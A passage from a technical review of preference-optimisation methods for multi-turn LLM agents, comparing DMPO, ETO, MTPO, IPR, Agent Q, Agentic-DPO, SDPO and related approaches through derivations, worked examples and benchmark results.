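Only the first state is certain to be the same in both attempts. After step 3 of the flight change, one transcript contains the fare rules and the other contains a completed booking, so their normalising terms generally differ. Even if $Z$ had the same value everywhere, unequal lengths would bias the comparison, because an attempt with 12 steps would contribute four more copies of $\beta \log Z$ than an attempt with 8.

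Their alternative, direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), makes two changes. It starts by replacing the penalty on drifting. DPO penalises changes in the probabilities of actions, while DMPO penalises changes in the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$, which is the share of its steps that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes each step count $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The best solution then has the familiar tilted form:

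$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Because occupancies add up to one over all states and actions together, the whole problem now has a single $Z$. An agent that strays from the expert's path can end up in states that the training data never covered, where one small error leads to another. Shi and colleagues also expect a penalty on occupancy to favour actions that bring the agent back to familiar states.

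The other change deals with length. DMPO replaces each attempt's total reward with a weighted average, numbering the steps from 0:

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{T}} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

The weights add up to one, so each attempt contributes exactly one $\beta \log Z$, and the two cancel whatever the lengths.

What remains is a ratio of occupancies, which looks hard to compute because it involves the behaviour of the environment. But each state is a full transcript, which only one sequence of actions and observations can produce. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and drop out:

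$$\frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)} = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

The first action appears in this ratio at every step, and the last action appears only at its own. Adding up the appearances with their discounts gives the final loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left( \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \phi(t,T_w) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \phi(t,T_l) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)} \right),$$

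$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

DMPO uses ETO's loss but weights each step, with later steps weighted less. For a task of five steps with $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are about 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 changes them only slightly, to nearly 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

In long runs, later steps can get very little weight. In a run of 156 steps, the average length in LongRCA Bench, an error at the 100th step would get a weight of about 0.00003 with $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest value that Shi and colleagues tried, the weight would be about 0.2.

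### What the reweighting gained

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in the same three environments. In their "clean" setting, they removed losing trajectories full of repeated actions or meaningless words. The table shows their scores out of 100 for Llama-2-7B, alongside those from the original ETO experiments. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to whether the kinds of task appeared in training.

| Experiments | Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
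|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ETO tests | Imitation only | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| Original ETO tests | ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| DMPO tests | Imitation only | 63.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| DMPO tests | ETO | 69.8 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| DMPO tests | DMPO | 70.1 | 72.4 | 61.7 |

In DMPO's experiments, most of the improvement over imitation came from using comparisons at all. ETO added between 5 and 12 points, and DMPO added another 3.9 on seen ScienceWorld tasks but less than a point elsewhere. The original ETO paper reports higher ScienceWorld scores than DMPO's. The two papers' imitation-only models differ by more than 10 points on seen tasks, so the training set-up matters at least as much here as the choice of loss.

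In the noisy setting, Shi and colleagues used the degenerate trajectories as the losers and compared DMPO with plain DPO on two models. DMPO did better in eight of ten comparisons, often by less than a point. It did worse on seen ALFWorld tasks with both models, scoring 43.3 to DPO's 47.4 with Llama and trailing by a negligible margin with Mistral-7B. DPO's results worsened quickly as the losing trajectories got longer, while DMPO's held steady. Small values of $\gamma$ worked best with noisy losers and larger values with clean ones. These results fit a modest explanation of DMPO's advantage, which is that late steps in a long failed trajectory are mostly noise and DMPO gives them little weight.

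Shi and colleagues also concede that their loss is an approximation, because the ideal occupancies may be impossible to achieve. For example, suppose the airline agent checks the fare rules in 20% of its runs and then finishes correctly in 16% of all runs. Only the correct finish earns a reward, of 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. Without discounting, the formula multiplies the ratio of those finishes to checks by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$. Correct finishes after a check would then have to be almost six times as common as the checks, which no policy can achieve.

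### Exact cancellation for predictable tools

The normalising terms can also cancel within a single trajectory instead of between two. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives this cancellation for models that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, running it and reading the output.

Their derivation works backwards from the last step. There the agent faces an ordinary single-reply problem, so DPO's solution applies, with the utility $u$ of the finished attempt as the reward. The best value that the agent can expect from that state, after subtracting the penalty for drifting, turns out to be $V(s_T) = \beta \log Z(s_T)$. One step earlier, an action is worth the average $V$ of the states it can lead to. Call this $Q(s_{T-1}, a)$ and use it as the reward for that step. Repeating the procedure back to the start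 gives, for the best policy $\pi^*$ at every step,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t).$$

If the code fully determines the output, each action leads to one known state, and $Q(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1})$. Adding up the steps then makes every intermediate value appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = u - V(s_1).$$

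Both attempts at a problem start from the same state, so $V(s_1)$ cancels when they are compared, even if their lengths differ. This gives a multi-turn DPO loss with the same form as ETO's, so ETO's loss is exact when the environment is deterministic. Shi and colleagues run into an obstacle because they apply the single-reply formula to each step's immediate reward and leave out the later rewards the step leads to. If their three simulators are deterministic, DMPO's gains over ETO must come from its weights, not from fixing the cancellation.

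When responses are unpredictable, a sum of terms $V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,V(s_{t+1})$ remains and measures luck. Suppose the airline agent finishes 90% of jobs when the customer answers a question clearly and 70% when the answer is vague, and the two are equally likely. A clear answer puts the attempt 0.1 above the average for the same question, and the loss attributes that difference to the agent's actions. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is biased for conversations with people or other models. They suggest training a second network to estimate the missing term, but did not try it.

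Their practical change is to mask the tool outputs, leaving that text out of the loss. Earlier applications of DPO treated the whole transcript as the model's own writing, so they also trained the model to predict what the Python interpreter would print. Badly written code can produce pages of error messages, and learning to predict them doesn't improve the model's reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues sampled 30 attempts at each problem and paired a random attempt that reached the right answer with a random one that did not. They threw out attempts that ignored a bug in the code and still gave the right answer, since the model had probably memorised the answer. They repeated the process three times, on about 20,000 problems each time.

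A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The same procedure without masking reached 81.7% and 48.9%. Across four models, masking added 1.1 to 2.5 points on each test.

Preference learning made the models more reliable but did not clearly extend what they could do. When Xiong and colleagues allowed more than 16 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the models scored about the same before and after training. Final answers also provide no way to rank two attempts that are both right or both wrong, so the training data never pairs a careful solution with a lucky one.

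### Finding a policy that no rival beats

Lang and colleagues developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) for conversations, where a method must tolerate unpredictable responses. They argue that labels on single turns are misleading. In MTPO, a human or other rater compares only final states, meaning complete conversations.

MTPO also drops the Bradley–Terry assumption that every conversation has a hidden score. Preferences can form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who compares robots on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. The same can happen with three airline agents that rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on speed, B, C, A on courtesy, and C, A, B on finding cheap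 flights. By the two-out-of-three rule, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Without scores to maximise, Lang and colleagues look for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers a conversation by $\pi$ to one by $\pi'$. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player of the game can gain by changing strategy. In the airline example, the equilibrium policy imitates A, B and C a third of the time each and wins half of its comparisons against each of them.

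To train individual turns, MTPO needs a measure of how much each one contributes. Lang and colleagues define a preference-based version of the Q-function:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[ P(s_{T+1} \succ \pi') - \alpha \sum_{k=t}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_k)\big) \,\middle|\, s_t, a_t \right].$$

The agent takes action $a_t$ and follows its own policy to the final state $s_{T+1}$. Its reward is the probability that a rater prefers the resulting conversation to one by the rival. The sum is the usual penalty for drifting, with strength $\alpha$. The rival starts at the beginning of the task rather than at $s_t$, so a turn is good only if it leads to conversations that compare well with all those the rival might produce, including ones that never pass through $s_t$.

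The rival is the current policy itself, an arrangement known as self-play. In each round, the policy becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta\, Q^{\pi,\pi}(s,a)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Actions that lead to better-than-usual conversations become more probable, and the reference policy pulls the result back towards itself. Lang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. Their bound on the remaining distance can grow with the cube of the number of turns, so it gives little reassurance for very long jobs.

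For language models, two extra networks approximate the procedure. A preference model compares two finished conversations, and a value network estimates how promising the conversation is at each turn. The rater's label still covers a whole conversation, but the value network lets training treat individual turns differently.

### Teachers, students and car dealers

Lang and colleagues tested MTPO in Education Dialogue, where a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. The teacher has to discover how the student likes to learn, for example through discussions or hands-on activities. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote the original dialogues. It also supplied all the preferences, in place of people, by judging which of two conversations was the better lesson.

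The experiment included two ways of training on single turns. In both, the teacher model wrote two possible replies at a given turn:

- For **single-turn-reward**, the judge saw the two replies and estimated which would be better for the conversation as a whole.
- For **single-turn-value**, the teacher and student continued from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the two complete conversations.

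The single-turn-value labels are step-level pairs of the kind that human raters rarely provide, with the consequences of both actions in view.

With a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, as the judge, the best version of MTPO won 65% of comparisons against RLHF on single-turn-reward labels, 63% against RLHF on single-turn-value labels, and 59% against multi-turn RLHF, which learns a score from comparisons of whole conversations. This version of MTPO plays against a blend of the current and reference policies. MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF more often when Gemini was the judge, winning 71% of comparisons with models of 770 million parameters and 86% with models of 3 billion.

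Showing the judge what happened next did not improve results. RLHF on single-turn-value labels, for which the judge saw the rest of the conversation, won only 48.5% of comparisons against RLHF on single-turn-reward labels, for which it had to guess. The judge's inability to foresee consequences therefore cannot fully explain why single-turn training does worse. Lang and colleagues suggest that the labels also go out of date during training. They add that comparing two replies from the same state cannot show whether the conversation should have taken a different path earlier.

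Gemini's role limits what the experiment can establish about people. Lang and colleagues accept this, describing the goal as matching Gemini's preferences and human evaluation as only a proxy for them. Comparing two full transcripts consistently may be easier for a language model than for a person, or the model may favour qualities that do not help anyone learn.

In Car Dealer, the other test, the agent sells a car, and the sale price serves as an objective reward. Lang and colleagues hid the prices from MTPO and gave it only comparisons derived from them. It reached an average score of 57.1, against 58.4 for reinforcement learning trained on the prices. When MTPO and multi-turn RLHF both relied on a model trained on a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO scored 58.6 and RLHF scored 53.2. Comparisons of complete conversations can evidently be nearly as useful for training as exact prices, at least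 in a short negotiation with a simulated customer.

### Preferences at every step

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, take the opposite view of what a rater should judge. They also look for a Nash equilibrium and also drop the Bradley–Terry assumption, but their two players receive a preference after every step. The players try to maximise the sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} P\big([s_t,a_t] \succ [s'_t,a'_t]\big),$$

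where $[s_t,a_t]$ is one player's transcript up to and including step $t$ and $[s'_t,a'_t]$ is the other's. Wu and colleagues argue that feedback on the final state alone neglects the intermediate steps. More frequent feedback shows the model which steps were right. And if two conversations end up similar but one was better early on, they think it deserves more credit.

Early credit can be misleading when early impressions are wrong. Suppose two agents each take five steps to handle a basic economy ticket, and their first two steps are identical. One then immediately rebooks the ticket, which breaks a rule. For the next two steps, 70% of raters prefer its transcript because it seems closer to finishing. By step 5, raters can see that it broke the rule, and only 10% still prefer it. Its total is $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 2.5$ out of 5, the same as that of the agent that followed the rules.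 If raters saw only the final transcripts, 90% would prefer the agent that followed the rules.

Wu and colleagues propose two algorithms, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO) and an "optimistic" version, OMPO, which extrapolates from the last two rounds of feedback. OMPO needs a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to get within a distance $\epsilon$ of equilibrium, while MPO needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. In practice, both algorithms sample several replies from the same state and compare them with a ready-made preference model. Although the method assumes a human preference at every step, the experiments use no human preferences.

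On MT-bench-101, a test of multi-turn conversation, GPT-4o mini graded the replies from 1 to 10. Mistral-7B scored 6.22 before training. DPO on complete conversations raised the score to 6.36 in the first round of training, but it fell to 5.39 by the third. MPO reached 6.74 and OMPO 6.78.

Much of this advantage over DPO comes from the loss rather than the finer labels. SPPO, which fits the policy to estimated win rates, scored 6.58 using complete conversations, slightly above the 6.55 for Step-DPO, which applies DPO to single turns. Comparing SPPO with MPO is a fairer test of step-level feedback, and they differ by about 0.16 points.

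Wu and colleagues also tried estimating the value of a reply from the rest of the conversation, as theory requires, but the final win rate was about the same as when they considered only the current turn. Planning probably matters less in these conversations than in Education Dialogue, where the teacher has to find out how the student learns. The main experiments do not include MTPO, so they don't show which approach works better when the benefit of a choice appears only later.

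Neither group tested tasks with dozens of tool calls. Colaço Carr and colleagues classify both MTPO and Wu and colleagues' methods as designed for a fixed, finite number of steps, and describe existing methods of this family as inefficient over long horizons.

### Good steps in losing trajectories

Trajectory-level DPO has a weakness that no treatment of the normalising term removes. Each update moves the policy in the direction

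$$\beta\, w \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l) \right),$$

where the single weight $w$ is the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the wrong attempt winning. Every action in the losing trajectory gets the same push downwards. The only exceptions are actions that the winner also took in exactly the same state, because their two terms cancel.

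In the earlier example, an attempt that checked the fare rules but booked the wrong Thursday flight lost to one that skipped the check. ETO's loss penalizes the check as heavily as the wrong booking. DMPO does worse in this case because it weights the check more heavily than the booking. If the check is the third of five steps and the booking is the fourth, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the harmless check has a weight of 0.54 and the wrong booking has a weight of 0.34.

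Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of trajectory-level DPO in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* and add that it slows learning. Reinforcement learning from final outcomes has the same flaw. *InT* (2026), a paper on credit assignment in mathematical reasoning, warns that the resulting noise can overwhelm the useful signal when an attempt has hundreds of steps.

Averaging over many pairs corrects some of the errors. The agent in the earlier example checks the fare rules half the time. It finishes 80% of jobs correctly after a check but only 30% after rebooking immediately. If developers pair its successes with its failures at random, the check will appear in about 73% of the winners and 22% of the losers. Training on all the pairs therefore favours checking, even though the check is often in the losing trajectory of an individual pair. In line with this, Zhang cites a theoretical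 result that DPO implicitly learns a value for every token, although these values are hard to extract.

The averaging works only if similar decisions appear in both winning and losing trajectories. In ETO, the winner is usually an expert's trajectory and the loser is the agent's own. If the agent has found a sound approach that the expert never uses, that approach appears only in losing trajectories, and adding more pairs of this kind will not correct the bias against it. Long tasks cause a different problem because two attempts soon reach different states, so few pairs give information about the same decision.

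The loss can also fall while the winning trajectory becomes less probable, if the losing trajectory's probability falls faster. Xiong and colleagues found that with a high learning rate, their model's reasoning collapsed after a few training steps. A lower rate, together with pairs sampled from the current model, prevented this.

Some methods compare only part of each trajectory to limit the harm from comparing whole ones. *SDPO* (2025), a method for agents that hold social conversations, selects a key segment of the better conversation and compares it with a segment of equal length from the worse one. It beat ETO and DMPO on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises developers to build pairs for individual steps. It reports that pairing whole trajectories lowers the success rate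 by about 6.5%, a figure from earlier work on a method called TGPO.

Truong and colleagues report a much larger difference. Trajectory-level DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's score on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, from 17.2% to 21.3%. Adding comparisons between matched steps of the winning and losing trajectories raised it to 36.2%. Better credit assignment may not explain all of that gain, because the labels for matched steps still come from the final outcome. A fare check in a losing trajectory is labelled worse than the matched step in the winning one, regardless of which step was better.

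## Making step-level pairs by branching and search

A developer can find out whether a fare check helped by rerunning the job from that point. The developer restores the simulator to its state before step 3, lets the agent finish the job several times after checking the fare rules and several times after rebooking at once, and counts the successes for each. If checking leads to success more often, it becomes the preferred action in the pair, and no rater has to judge it. Each continuation is called a rollout, and the average result over randomly sampled rollouts is a Monte Carlo estimate of the action's value.

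Branching and search work only where the developer can restore the environment to an earlier state and a program can score the final result, as in most simulated shops, households and databases.

### The basic procedure

1. Choose a state $s_t$ from an attempt at a task and restore the environment to it.
2. Obtain two or more candidate actions, either by sampling them from the policy or by taking one from an expert's demonstration.
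3. Execute each candidate, then run $n$ rollouts to the end of the task and record their scores $R_1, \dots, R_n$.
4. Estimate the value of each candidate as $\hat{Q}(s_t,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$.
5. If two estimates differ by more than a threshold, store the two actions as a preference pair. Otherwise discard them.
6. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, and repeat with the improved policy.

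$\hat{Q}$ estimates $Q(s,a)$ for the policy that completes the rollouts, so these pairs can go out of date, as human labels can.

### IPR: branching off an expert's path

In *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) were early to apply this idea to agents. Their method, IPR, first trains Llama-2-7B to imitate expert trajectories. A frozen copy of the resulting model, called the "scorer", then completes the rollouts.

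The agent then follows an expert's trajectory up to step $t$, chooses its own next action and finishes the task. The scorer runs five rollouts after the expert's action and five after the agent's. IPR keeps the pair if the rollouts after the agent's action score lower on average by more than a threshold and the agent's own attempt also scored lower than the expert's. The threshold ranges from 0.01 in the online shop WebShop to 0.5 in the household simulator ALFWorld, on a scale where a perfect result scores 1.

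Each side of an IPR pair covers more than one action. The winner is everything the expert did from step $t$ onwards, and the loser is everything the agent did from the same state. Training therefore no longer penalizes the steps before $t$, but it still penalizes every later step in the losing attempt.

The training loss combines DPO on these pairs, DPO on whole trajectories as in ETO, and continued imitation of the expert. The improved agent then collects new pairs, for up to four rounds. The table shows average scores out of 100.

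| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL (database queries) | ALFWorld, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.4 |
| IPR without the step-level loss | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |

Removing the step-level loss lowers performance by 3 to 5 points, which is the paper's best evidence that the branched pairs matter. Removing the trajectory-level loss lowers performance by 1 to 2.3 points.

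IPR's advantage over ETO shrank in a later replication. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) reran both methods with two newer Qwen2.5 models, averaging over the same three environments. IPR scored 55.5 to ETO's 55.4 with the smaller model and 63.8 to 63.5 with the larger one, and repeated runs of one method varied by more than that. The smaller gap may be partly because they collected data for only one round. In the original WebShop experiment, IPR scored 63.6 after one round and needed four to reach 71.3.

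Xiong, Song and colleagues also checked IPR's labels against a hand-written formula that scores each WebShop page by how closely its products match the shopper's request. The order of IPR's pairs matched the formula's up to 82% of the time, depending on the scorer and the number of rollouts.

### How often rollouts get the order wrong

Suppose action A truly leads to success 60% of the time and action B 50%. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the numbers of successes in $n$ rollouts from each. The chance that B comes out ahead is

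$$P(Y > X) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{\,n-k}\; P(Y > k), \qquad P(Y>k) = \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.5^n .$$

| Rollouts from each action | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.4% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| 8 | 56.3% | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| 64 | 85.4% | 3.7% | 10.9% |

If the true gap between two actions is 10 points, the worse action scores higher about a quarter of the time with eight rollouts from each, and still about one time in ten with 64. The error rate falls slowly because the standard error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts. Getting the error rate down to 5% takes about 120 rollouts from each action, or about 520 if the true gap is 5 points.

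Large differences are much easier to detect. If 80% of jobs succeed after a fare check and 30% succeed after rebooking immediately, eight rollouts from each action will rank the two in the wrong order less than 1% of the time. Branching is therefore good at finding blunders but poor at ranking two reasonable actions, a task that human annotators also found hard.

When two steps have true success rates of 60% and 50% and each gets eight rollouts, 31% of the untied comparisons have the wrong label. Requiring a lead of at least three successes lowers that to 20% but discards three quarters of the comparisons.

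Now count the rollouts for a 20-step task. Comparing two actions at every step, with eight rollouts each, takes

$$20 \times 2 \times 8 = 320$$

rollouts, and with 64 it takes 2,560. If every attempt ends at step 20, a rollout that starts after step $t$ adds $20 - t$ steps, so the totals are 3,040 and 24,320 additional steps. For 1,000 tasks, the agent would take about 3 million or 24 million steps.

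Gao, Sun and colleagues found that collecting data in ALFWorld with the smaller Qwen model took about 30,000 model calls for ETO and about 750,000 for the step-level part of IPR. ETO took just over one hour, and the step-level part of IPR took more than six.

Mislabelled pairs do not necessarily ruin training, because sampling errors are random and average out over similar decisions in many tasks. A decision that comes up only a few times has too few pairs for this to happen.

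### Tree search and Agent Q

IPR uses each rollout to evaluate only one action. Tree search gets more evidence from the same amount of computation, because an attempt that passes through 20 actions provides evidence about all 20. Agent Q (Putta et al., 2024), another early system, used tree search to make preference pairs for agents that operate websites.

Agent Q relies on Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a state, and each branch is an action. In every round, the search starts at the beginning of the task and repeatedly picks the action with the highest value of

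$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the action there, and $c$ sets how much it explores. The first term favours actions that have worked and the second favours actions it has rarely tried. On reaching a new state, the search adds several candidate actions, plays one attempt to the end, and uses the result to update the average of every action along the path.

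Afterwards, two actions from the same state become a pair if their values differ enough. Agent Q's values combine the success averages with a language model's ranking of the candidates, so the labels do not come from outcomes alone. In a restaurant-booking task, training raised the success rate of Llama 3 70B from 18.6% to 81.7%, and letting the trained agent search before acting raised it to 95.4%. The rise to 81.7% combines the effects of the search, the language model's rankings and the training, so it does not isolate the effect of the step-level pairs.

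Search also visits promising actions often and poor ones rarely, which suits finding a good route better than comparing two actions. In the 60-to-50 example, the standard error of the difference is 14 points with 25 rollouts for each action, but about 18 points with 40 for one and 10 for the other.

### What followed

Researchers still use the IPR recipe. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) runs rollouts from two candidate actions, keeps the pair if the gap between their results exceeds a threshold, and trains with DPO plus imitation. The training is meant to teach agents when to explore and when to turn back. The policy that completes the rollouts was trained only on direct paths to success, with all backward moves removed, because loops made the estimates noisier. The labels therefore describe how well a more focused agent would finish rather than how well the agent in training would.

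Other methods get their pairs by correcting failed runs. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which changes steps in a failed run to find the ones that caused the failure, then pairs each wrong step with a validated correction.

Much of the newer work skips the stored pairs and uses the branches directly in reinforcement learning. It often starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs several attempts at a task and rewards each according to how it compares with the group's average. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey agents that operate graphical interfaces and find that DPO is the dominant method for training on fixed data and GRPO for training while the agent interacts with the environment.

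*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) compares each rollout with the others from the same branching point, and branches more at steps where the policy is uncertain. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) allocates more of its rollouts to states it rates as informative. In *BranPO* (2026), a method for search agents, branches share their early steps and differ only in their endings. The paper shows that the resulting update resembles DPO on a pair of endings. BranPO branches late because search agents make most of their errors near the end, and reusing the long shared beginning saves work.

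### Pairs from a map of an app

Rollouts are unnecessary if the developer already knows where every action leads. In *ReachAgent*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an existing map of 49 apps to train an agent to operate phone apps. The map, built by automated exploration, records each app's screens and which actions lead from one to another, so a program can look up whether an action lies on a route that completes the task.

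Each action falls into one of four levels:

- **Golden** actions lie on the reference route or on another working route of the same length.
- **Longer** actions lead to a working route with more steps.
- **Incomplete** actions do not lead to any route that completes the task.
- **Invalid** actions are impossible on the current screen.

ReachAgent works through the training tasks again, and whenever it chooses an action worse than a golden action, that choice becomes the rejected action in a pair. Otherwise, the rejected action is a worse one picked at random from the same screen. This produced 259,742 pairs, one for every step in the training set, but only 48,013 of the rejected actions were the agent's own mistakes. The rest were random alternatives, many of which the agent would probably never have chosen.

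Applying DPO to these pairs raised the share of completed tasks from 44.9% to 46.4%. Both versions of the agent had the same imitation training, so this gain comes from the preference stage. The full system beat the previous best agent by 6.6 points, but most of that lead came from extra imitation tasks and from restricting clicks to the centres of buttons and other elements.

Accuracy on individual steps hardly changed. Wu, Liu and colleagues explain that the pairs favor any short route that finishes the task, whereas the accuracy measure counts only the reference action as correct. The map also omits some of an app's functions, because random exploration does not find them all. An action that leads to the goal through an unexplored screen would wrongly count as incomplete.

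### The expert's action against the agent's likely mistake

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds pairs from expert trajectories without a map or rollouts. At each of the expert's states, the agent in training, called the student, proposes four possible next actions. The method discards any that it cannot parse or that amount to the same decision as the expert's. The expert's action becomes the winner, and the remaining proposal to which the student gives the highest probability becomes the loser. The method never executes the losing action. It collects new losing actions from the student several times during training, which keeps the pairs relevant as the student improves.

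The two actions in a pair can also differ in format, and DPO might learn to prefer one tool-call style instead of the better decision. Chen and Yuille therefore show the same decision in several formats, with tools renamed or calls written in a different syntax, and always use the same format for both actions in a pair.

The best control for Agentic-DPO is a model trained to imitate the expert in all of these formats, but without any losing actions. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved 23.8% with the control training and 41.4% with Agentic-DPO. On Mind2Web, a test of choosing the right action on websites, adding the contrast with likely mistakes raised the share of correct steps from 52.4% to 64.4%. On StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, it added only 1.9 points to the control's 92.2%.

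GRPO reached 40.0% on the same retail tasks, about the same as Agentic-DPO, but each of its training steps took 13.6 times as long as a step of ordinary imitation learning, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO. ETO averaged 20.9%, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points across runs.

Imitation remains essential to the method. A 2-billion-parameter model scored zero on StableToolBench without an initial round of imitation, because its actions did not follow the required format. Removing imitation from the preference stage lowered its score from 90.9% to 72.5%. When Xiong, Song and colleagues removed the imitation loss from IPR, its database score dropped from 61.3 to 31.7. Imitation helps keep DPO from making the winning action less probable along with the losing one, which is a particular danger when few of the possible actions are correct.

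Agentic-DPO treats any action that differs from the expert's as worse. Suppose the expert looks up the fare rules before searching for Thursday flights, and the student would search first. Either order works, but the pair marks searching first as a mistake. With a suitable threshold, IPR would probably discard this pair because its rollouts would show little difference between the two actions. Agentic-DPO avoids those rollouts by relying on the expert's choice. It also trains only on states the expert visited, so it cannot teach the student to recover from states the expert never reached.

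### Segments of a conversation

In conversations, a single turn may be too short to compare, because persuading someone or reaching a compromise usually takes several. *SDPO* starts from simulated conversations in which the agent scored below 7 out of 10 for achieving its goal. GPT-4o identifies the turn where the agent went wrong, and the agent redoes the conversation five times from just before that turn. If the best new version scores higher than the original, GPT-4o selects from it the stretch of turns that made the difference. The pair consists of that stretch and an equally long one from the failed conversation, which avoids bias from unequal lengths.

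On the SOTOPIA benchmark, a Llama 3.1 model talking to a copy of itself achieved these average goal scores:

| Training | Turns compared | Goal score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 7.81 |
| DPO | The first turn that differs | 7.95 |
| SDPO, fixed length | Three from each side | 8.40 |
| SDPO, fixed length | Five from each side | 8.34 |
| SDPO, full method | A length chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 |
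| All turns after the error | Unequal lengths | 8.19 |
| ETO | Whole conversations | 8.29 |

Comparing single turns helped least. Branching alone was apparently not enough either, because using everything after the branching point did slightly worse than ETO, which restarts conversations from the beginning. The improvement came from cutting both sides of each pair to a relevant segment of equal length. When the losing segment had three turns and the winning one had one, training collapsed and the agent could no longer hold a conversation.

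In the same experiment, continuations by GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than the agent's own, but training on them as winners produced a worse agent, with a goal score of 8.11 instead of 8.42. The SDPO paper suggests that the agent assigned too low a probability to the stronger model's replies. Agentic-DPO did well with expert winners, though it also kept training the model to imitate them.

### Groups of steps and a curriculum

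Hierarchical preference learning (HPL), from Gao, Sun and colleagues, makes a similar compromise for tasks with tools. GPT-4o divides an expert's trajectory into groups of steps that each form a subtask, such as finding an apple or cleaning it. From the start of each group, the agent generates an alternative with the same number of steps. HPL then runs five rollouts from the end of each group to estimate how good the resulting position is. If three of the five rollouts after an apple-cleaning group succeed, that group gets a value of 0.6.

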